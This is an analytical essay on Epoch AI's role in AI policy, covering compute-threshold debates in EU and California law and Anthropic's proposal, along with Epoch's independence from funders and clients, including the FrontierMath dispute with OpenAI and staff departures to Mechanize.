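Reinforcement learning after pre-training, in which a model attempts problems and learns from the successful attempts, has weakened the connection. Erben and colleagues report that the Chinese company DeepSeek used about 20 percent of the compute for its R1 model on post-training to improve reasoning. They estimate that fine-tuning on example answers, an older kind of post-training, took about 1 percent as much compute as pre-training for Llama 3.1 405B. They also describe a small model whose score on a test of school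 mathematics rose from 45 to 68 percent after extra training that used about 2 percent as much compute as its original training.

A threshold could count the extra compute, as California's definition does. Erben and colleagues would count any computation that updates the final model, and any that produces training material tailored to the model's current state. AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go by playing against itself, shows why they include the training material. Searching for a good move took about 500 times as much computation as training on that move, so a rule that covered only the training step would have missed almost all of the computation.

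Synthetic data is a harder case. The study would exclude the compute used to generate text that a developer could reuse to train other models, partly because it is hard to tell from a dataset which model wrote it. But a recital to the AI Act lists synthetic data generation among the activities whose compute counts. If regulators followed the study, a developer could use a lot of compute to generate such data and still stay under the threshold.

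Counting all compute also doesn't help if a small extra amount produces a large gain. Erben and colleagues concede that thresholds would stop working if companies kept reusing old models and improving them with little compute, though they saw no sign of this happening. OpenAI's shift toward post-training with GPT-5, soon after the experts finished, makes it hard to say the same today, although it doesn't quite match the case they feared, because post-training a large model now takes a lot of compute itself.

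Another problem is that a training compute threshold does not count computation at the time of use, although models such as OpenAI's o1 give better answers when they reason about a question for longer. The study's general answer to such gaps is that a threshold need not be perfect, since the EU can also classify models below it. That is a reasonable answer for the EU, but California's definition of a frontier model has no such second route. The EU's route also relies on a regulator noticing the model, and the threshold was supposed to save regulators from looking at every model.

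*Beyond FLOPs* (2026) argues that definitions based on FLOP may become less suited to regulators' aims as new designs reduce the compute that developers need. If the eight-month halving time that Ho and colleagues estimated holds for a particular ability, training a model with an ability that takes 10^26 FLOP today will take 10^25 in about 27 months. Anyone worried about such an ability, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, would therefore want to lower the threshold over time.

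Erben and colleagues recommend raising the compute threshold because they want to monitor the most advanced models in any given year, whatever those models can do. Lowering it would bring in many older models, and they think regulators should first try other tools when dangerous abilities spread to cheaper models. They also suggest that society may adapt, so that a once risky model becomes harmless. This last argument is weaker, because people may learn to recognize AI-written scams in two years, but defenses against engineered diseases could take much longer.

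On the other hand, a line that is too broad would put unnecessary rules on relatively benign models, as the Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) points out. Better data from Epoch could show lawmakers how many models each line would cover, but they would still have to weigh the harm of a line that is too broad against the harm of one that is too narrow.

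### Anthropic's lower line

In June 2026 Anthropic proposed a framework that would keep the lower threshold but exempt small companies (Anthropic, 2026). The rules would apply to developers whose models need more than 10^25 FLOP and who either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. A government agency would review these criteria at least once a year. Anthropic also expects that the compute needed for dangerous models may fall, and suggests that lawmakers might eventually need a threshold based on models' abilities.

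Anthropic's compute threshold is a tenth of the one that Erben and colleagues recommended, but the two proposals are closer than that difference suggests. Erben and colleagues wanted to protect small developers and limit the regulator's workload, and Anthropic's financial tests would achieve much of that. Anthropic's version would probably cover more models from each large company, but it would exempt a poorer company that trained a dangerous model cheaply, which becomes more likely as costs fall.

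Anthropic's interests are mixed. A lower threshold would cover wealthy rivals that use less compute, but also most of Anthropic's own models, many of which might fall below 10^26. The company has also been fairly consistent. When it endorsed California's bill, it listed the 10^26 threshold among the things later policy should build on.

The California Department of Technology must recommend by January 1, 2027, and every year after that, whether to change the law's definitions, including the compute threshold. It has to consider whether developers can tell in advance if the law covers them and whether outsiders can verify it. Compute does well on both points, so public estimates could be useful in that review. In November, the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced a separate set of recommendations, which includes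 baseline standards for all AI companies and a power to limit AI systems that design their own successors. If the state adopted those standards as described, the exact compute threshold would matter less.

### Forecasts, chip exports and private advice

Outside the law, people use Epoch's data most visibly in arguments about AI timelines. Sevilla has said that two of the best-known forecasts of rapid progress, the 2025 scenario *AI 2027* and Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, rely heavily on Epoch. Sevilla has an interest in saying so, but the claim has some support. According to Epoch, Aschenbrenner gave it $200,000 in January 2025 for a pilot of a new benchmark, which suggests that he valued its work.

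Both forecasts depend on assumptions beyond the data. Four years of growth at four- to five-fold a year would multiply training compute by about 250 to 600. A forecaster must also judge what AI could do with that much compute, and people who accept the same growth rate can make forecasts that differ by decades. If a politician reads *AI 2027* and takes AI more seriously, Epoch has contributed, but so have the scenario's much more speculative assumptions. Muehlhauser's testimonial is more direct evidence that Epoch's work is used, but it doesn't show that any grant would have gone differently without it.

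Epoch's figures are also relevant to US restrictions on chip exports to China. Epoch estimates that China has received about 10 percent of the world's AI computing capacity since 2022. Someone who favors the restrictions could take this as a sign that they work, while an opponent could point to American companies' lost sales. The estimate has not been shown to have changed any export rule.

Governments have also consulted Epoch AI directly. It lists consultations for the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology in 2024/25 and technical consultations for the EU AI Office in 2026. An agency that asks for technical advice probably has a decision in mind, so these consultations are better evidence of influence than mentions in a report. But the list doesn't include the questions or the answers, and Epoch AI acknowledges that it can't always publish its work for governments on sensitive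 topics. It says it might publish analysis of how many developers a compute threshold would affect and how far the threshold would have to rise to keep that number small. The list doesn't show whether the AI Office asked for this analysis in 2026, but the EU's threshold stayed at 10^25 at least until October of that year.

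## Epoch's independence: what it promises and what the record shows

People who disagree about AI policy can all use Epoch's numbers, as long as they believe that nobody who pays Epoch has distorted them. Epoch has made public promises to earn that trust, and several disputes since late 2024 have tested those promises.

### Promises and interests

Epoch AI publishes its promises on the same page as its list of donors. It says it takes no side on whether AI progress is good and doesn't lobby or make policy recommendations, though it may point out what a policy would lead to. It also promises to disclose research sponsorship and data access agreements with industry.

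Epoch lists editorial independence there as one of six questions it asks itself when choosing a partner. It says it cares deeply about being free to state what it believes, whoever paid for the research. But a question to weigh is weaker than a condition that every contract must meet, and Epoch admits exceptions to another item on the list, public release of the work. The item on editorial independence also seems fairly new, since it was missing when Epoch's director, Jaime Sevilla, set out nearly the same list in Epoch AI's *What is Epoch?* (2025).

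These promises cover funders in general without naming Coefficient Giving, and the promise on disclosure covers only industry. Epoch publishes its large donations anyway, but not their terms, such as whether a donor may see work before publication. Some organizations go further. The *Independence and Transparency Policy* of Transluce, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, rules out any funding that would give the funder editorial control or put areas of research off limits.

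Epoch also works for the companies it studies. OpenAI commissioned the FrontierMath benchmark and, in 2026, an audit of the benchmark's data and a tool for checking answers to a newer set of open problems. Epoch has evaluated models for Google DeepMind and xAI, and ran a small benchmark pilot for Anthropic. Its other clients include the UK government, the EU AI Office and the investment firms Bridgewater and Sequoia Capital Global Equities. Epoch does not publish its fees for any of this work, so readers can work out how much Coefficient Giving has given it but not how much OpenAI has paid. Transluce, by contrast, publishes the share of its revenue that comes from AI companies and their employees. In 2025, 32 percent came from the personal holdings of Anthropic employees and 6 percent from those of OpenAI employees.

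Epoch also holds AI and semiconductor stocks in its reserves. It reasons that they would rise in value if AI took off, so it would have more to spend when its work matters most. This is a sensible hedge, but it gives Epoch a financial interest in the industry it measures. Transformer's *Editorial standards and ethics* bars the AI news outlet's staff from owning shares in companies they cover or funds focused on AI, but allows broad index funds.

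These interests mostly favor findings of rapid AI progress, so they don't cancel out. AI companies want their models to score well, and AI stocks rise when investors expect rapid growth. A funder that fears a catastrophe within fifteen years will find it easier to persuade others if progress looks fast. Epoch has still published findings that go against these interests, including the slowdown in the growth of computing capacity and the fact that OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5.

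### The FrontierMath dispute

Epoch's most serious known lapse involved a client, OpenAI. OpenAI commissioned and owns 300 FrontierMath problems, according to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. Epoch may test any company's models on the problems and publish the results, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else.

When Epoch announced the FrontierMath benchmark in November 2024, it did not mention OpenAI. It had asked for permission to name the company but received it only shortly before OpenAI presented its o3 model on December 20. *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’: OpenAI’s critics seize on math benchmarking scandal* (Meyer, 2025) reported that o3 scored a little over 25 percent on the benchmark, where earlier models had scored less than 2 percent. Also on December 20, Epoch posted a new version of its paper that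 thanked OpenAI for its support, which the four earlier versions had not done.

Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems didn't know who was paying. They had signed confidentiality agreements, and Epoch had told them not to email problems or write them in online editors, in case the answers leaked. In January 2025, one of Epoch's contractors complained in *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, that people had a right to know their work might help a company improve its models. Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, apologized in a reply, writing that the contract had prevented Epoch from disclosing its funding source or OpenAI's access, and that Epoch should have negotiated harder.

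Epoch AI later gave a slightly different account, saying the contract had never stopped it from telling contributors that an AI company was the sponsor. The two accounts are consistent if Epoch could mention a company but not name it. Besiroglu said Epoch had told some of the mathematicians that much. So the contract explains why Epoch didn't name OpenAI to them, but Epoch was at fault for telling many of them nothing about the sponsor. Sevilla later wrote that Epoch had told only the contributors who explicitly asked.

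The apology also made the safeguards sound better than they were. Besiroglu wrote that a "hold-out set" of problems OpenAI had not seen allowed Epoch to check the company's results independently. But Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, wrote at about the same time that Epoch was still developing the set. In its clarification, Epoch wrote that it was finalizing a set of 50 problems for which OpenAI would receive the questions but not the solutions. OpenAI's promise not to train on the other problems was only verbal.

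One commenter on the post argued that unlimited access to the test could help a company even if it didn't train on the answers. The company could run the test on many small experimental models, see which methods raise the score, and so improve faster, while a company that only submits its finished model for grading learns much less. People at OpenAI denied having used the problems to guide the development of o3, but outsiders can't check this. In an interview that Meyer quotes, the AI researcher Gary Marcus called OpenAI's presentation of the model "manipulative and disgraceful." Marcus also wanted to know what OpenAI's business arrangements with Epoch were.

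In June 2025, Sevilla promised that Epoch would tell all contributors about sponsors, keep ownership of future benchmarks and offer AI companies access on equal terms. He also conceded that OpenAI's exclusive access had reduced confidence in FrontierMath results for OpenAI's models. The arrangement continued after the dispute, but Epoch no longer hides it. Epoch's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* names OpenAI as a supporter, and Epoch's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* states that OpenAI has exclusive access to part of the benchmark.

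In May 2026 Epoch announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of FrontierMath's problems. After human checks, it corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and removed another 12, for a total of 42 percent. Epoch deserves credit for publishing such an embarrassing finding about its best-known product. The disclosure is weaker evidence of independence from OpenAI, which is listed as the client for a FrontierMath data audit that year and so may have paid for the search for errors.

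Open Philanthropy had no known part in the secrecy. Two months after the dispute, it made a small grant to improve the benchmark. The affair complicates the usual advice that Epoch should rely less on a single donor, because AI companies are among the most likely sources of other money. Jaime Sevilla told donors on the funding site Manifund that Epoch planned to keep building benchmarks with OpenAI and other AI companies.

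### Mechanize and the complaint about safety money

In April 2025 Besiroglu and two other Epoch researchers, Matthew Barnett and Ege Erdil, announced that they had left to found Mechanize. The company builds simulated workplaces, tests and training data for AI, and aims to automate the whole economy. Sevilla later counted four employees who had left for Mechanize, including Besiroglu. Epoch shared the announcement and wished the founders luck.

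The news angered many people in effective altruism, a movement whose members try to do as much good as possible with their money and careers, and many of whom worry about AI. Open Philanthropy had given Epoch millions of dollars from a program meant to reduce AI risk, and some of the people it had supported were now trying to speed AI up. Critics in online discussions called this a betrayal and said it would make people warier of sharing what they knew with forecasting groups.

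One commenter asked whether Epoch should return money to donors. In early 2023 Epoch was raising funds to last until September 2025, so donations from people worried about safety might have paid for work after Epoch's outlook had changed. The commenter compared this to a progressive campaign group that turns moderate while still holding its old donors' money, but granted that Epoch's shift was smaller and that the donors had arguably received the research they paid for.

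Others replied that Epoch had never claimed to be a safety group. This is mostly right, but the critics' mistake was understandable. *Announcing Epoch* (Sevilla, Villalobos and colleagues, 2022) listed Open Philanthropy as a close collaborator, and Epoch later raised money and advertised jobs on the movement's main forum. Still, a group can serve safety researchers without sharing all their conclusions, and Open Philanthropy could have asked about the staff's views before funding Epoch.

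The case for a refund looks weak, because Open Philanthropy described its large grants as general support for studying trends in machine learning, and Epoch went on studying them. The critics make a better point when they say that a grant also gives people skills, contacts and a reputation, which they can use anywhere. Some former Epoch staff used theirs to start Mechanize, but Marius Hobbhahn, another co-founder of Epoch, left to start Apollo Research, which studies whether AI systems scheme against their users. How much harm Mechanize could do also depends on whether it succeeds, and most start-ups with such ambitions fail.

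Some critics wanted Epoch to hire more carefully. But if it hired only people who expect dangerous AI soon, its forecasts would tend to reflect what those people already believed. One critic suggested hiring people with varied beliefs and setting firm norms against profiting from what they learn. That would be better than screening hires for their opinions, but hard to enforce, since few researchers would give up the right to start a company. Sevilla's own policy is looser. When staff want to make money from work they did at Epoch, the organization "might negotiate deals with them at a fair price".

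### A director who doubts the danger

Sevilla joined the argument about Mechanize and made it more heated. Sevilla had co-founded Epoch partly to learn about AI risk but had since become more skeptical of it. On balance, Sevilla supported faster AI development so that people alive now could benefit, including older relatives. Sevilla was not very concerned about a violent AI takeover, but was concerned about concentration of power and a gradual loss of human control.

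Sevilla also would not personally accept a 100-year wait to cut the risk of a bad outcome from 15 percent to 1 percent, because everyone Sevilla knows would probably be dead by then. Sevilla would seriously consider the wait if it cut the risk a hundredfold. Sevilla added that nobody was likely to face such a choice, and that others at Epoch held different views.

In sharp contrast, Luke Muehlhauser, who runs the AI governance program at Epoch's funder, Coefficient Giving, has written that building superintelligence under anything like current conditions would probably kill or disempower everyone. That is his own reading of the arguments, and giving weight to other people's opinions makes the conclusion less certain.

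Epoch has also published views that its funder had reason to dislike. In early 2025 a future founder of Mechanize said on Epoch's YouTube channel that AI able to do most things a person can was 30 to 40 years away. At the time, Open Philanthropy was funding work on the premise that catastrophe might come within about 15 years.

Open Philanthropy kept funding Epoch after Sevilla's remarks. Epoch dates an $8.5 million grant to the month of the Mechanize announcement, so Open Philanthropy had probably decided on it earlier. But the 2026 grants, including the $22.7 million in October, came long after the remarks. This is good evidence that the funder doesn't require Epoch's director to agree with it about AI risk.

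Coefficient Giving might tolerate a skeptical director and still steer Epoch's choice of projects, or Epoch's staff might avoid some questions without being asked to. But Coefficient Giving uses Epoch's estimates in its own forecasts, so it has a reason not to push for alarming figures that would mislead it too. That doesn't protect the public in areas where Coefficient Giving wants to persuade others more than it wants to learn.

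### Personal advice and official neutrality

The 2025 study for the European Commission was a difficult case for Epoch's rule against policy recommendations, because Sevilla and three co-authors advised the EU to raise its compute threshold tenfold. The wording of the rule allowed this. Sevilla wrote in June 2025, the month the experts finished their work, that Epoch makes no official recommendations but encourages its staff to offer personal opinions. The study carries a disclaimer that authorship does not imply endorsement by the authors' employers.

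The distinction is thin in practice, because Sevilla runs Epoch and the study relied on Epoch's data. An official in Brussels would reasonably take the advice as coming from Epoch, despite the disclaimer. Epoch allows itself to calculate how far a threshold must rise to keep the number of affected developers small, and the experts went only one step further by telling lawmakers to raise it. A stricter rule would bar at least the director from advising on laws that depend on Epoch's estimates, but regulators would then lose the advice of one of the people who understand those estimates best.

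The advice itself doesn't suggest that the funder was behind it. A higher threshold brings fewer models under the rules, which is not what one would expect from a donor secretly campaigning for broader regulation. It would also have kept the regulator focused on the most advanced models, a goal that someone worried about catastrophe could easily share.

### Work that Epoch held back

The clearest evidence that worries about AI risk have affected what Epoch publishes is a policy Sevilla described in a comment on the 2022 launch announcement. Any staff member could object to a planned paper or post. If the staff concluded that publishing would do more harm than good, Epoch would hold the work back, and if they couldn't agree, it would ask "trusted partners" for advice. Epoch shared some of its unpublished work privately.

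Zach Stein-Perlman, a reader, asked how often this happened. On July 1, 2022, Sevilla recalled three in-depth discussions about particular pieces, none of which had led to a substantive change. But he said that in at least three other cases Epoch had dropped a project or edited information out of an article because of considerations like "we may not want to call attention about this topic". Sevilla also downvoted the question, explaining that an organization with secret projects might have to lie to answer it. He later withdrew the downvote.

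Nothing in the exchange suggests that Open Philanthropy asked for any of these changes. Sevilla did not name the trusted partners. Open Philanthropy was one of Epoch's close collaborators at the time, but that doesn't show that anyone there gave such advice. In the same discussion, Sevilla argued that people in AI safety had become too secretive. More likely, Epoch's staff shared some of the funder's worries in 2022 and acted on them.

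The effect may be much the same for someone who relies on the data. An outsider can check a published estimate but can't notice a missing one. Epoch could fairly easily report each year how many projects it had held back and the general reasons, without naming the topics.

### The funder's wider network

Other criticism concerns Coefficient Giving's reach. Bordelon (2023) reported in Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Critics worried that the fellows would push AI catastrophe to the top of the agenda, crowd out other problems and benefit the leading AI companies, some of which had ties to the funder. Many of the fellows came through the Horizon Institute. Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight,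 a watchdog group, called the arrangement a conflict of interest, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. Horizon replied that it pursues no particular policy goals and doesn't screen fellows for their ideology.

Crozier (2026) made a similar criticism of groups that warn of AI's harms in *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*. Stan (2026) reported in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that Coefficient Giving's next wave of funding depends on two AI companies listing on the stock market. If so, funding for monitoring the industry will grow with the industry's share prices.

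*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) turned this into a general argument. It describes billionaires who invest in AI companies and also fund charities, which fund supposedly independent evaluators, with staff moving between all of them. Bak-Coleman asks how people would feel if oil companies and their investors had set up the groups that check on the industry. The essay is about members of an association of evaluators and doesn't name Epoch, but parts of its description fit Epoch. Tom Davidson advised Epoch while at Open Philanthropy and later joined its board, and Epoch tests the models of companies that pay it.

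Bak-Coleman borrows a test from METR, an evaluation group. An assessment fails if a reasonable outsider who knew all the details would trust it materially less. FrontierMath failed, as Sevilla more or less admitted. Epoch's counts of chips and data centers probably pass, since anyone can compare them with company accounts and satellite images. Forecasts and estimates for secretive companies fall somewhere in between because they depend more on judgment.

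Some people doubted that Open Philanthropy's staff and grantees would speak against the leading AI companies. Muehlhauser responded with a list of cases in which they had, then corrected it when a reader pointed out that it included journalists Open Philanthropy had never funded. Muehlhauser also acknowledged that Good Ventures, the foundation that provides most of the money, does not consider itself the right funder for some kinds of right-of-center advocacy on AI policy. Other donors have paid for some of that work, but a donor's preferences clearly affect which groups grow, even when nobody interferes with what they write.

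A funder would most plausibly influence Epoch by choosing which data to pay for. Coefficient Giving paid for the data center tracker, which is useful to anyone who wants to regulate AI through its hardware. A donor mainly worried about surveillance or job losses might have paid for different statistics. Even if each of Epoch's numbers is right, the overall picture could still reflect what one funder considers important.

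After the Mechanize dispute, one critic called for a second organization to do similar work. Someone at Epoch welcomed the idea and listed several groups whose research already overlaps with Epoch's, including METR, the AI Index, Artificial Analysis and MIT FutureTech. These groups could help catch Epoch's errors. But MIT FutureTech, led by Neil Thompson, has also received about $20 million from Open Philanthropy, so it is not a fully independent check on which questions Epoch chooses to study.
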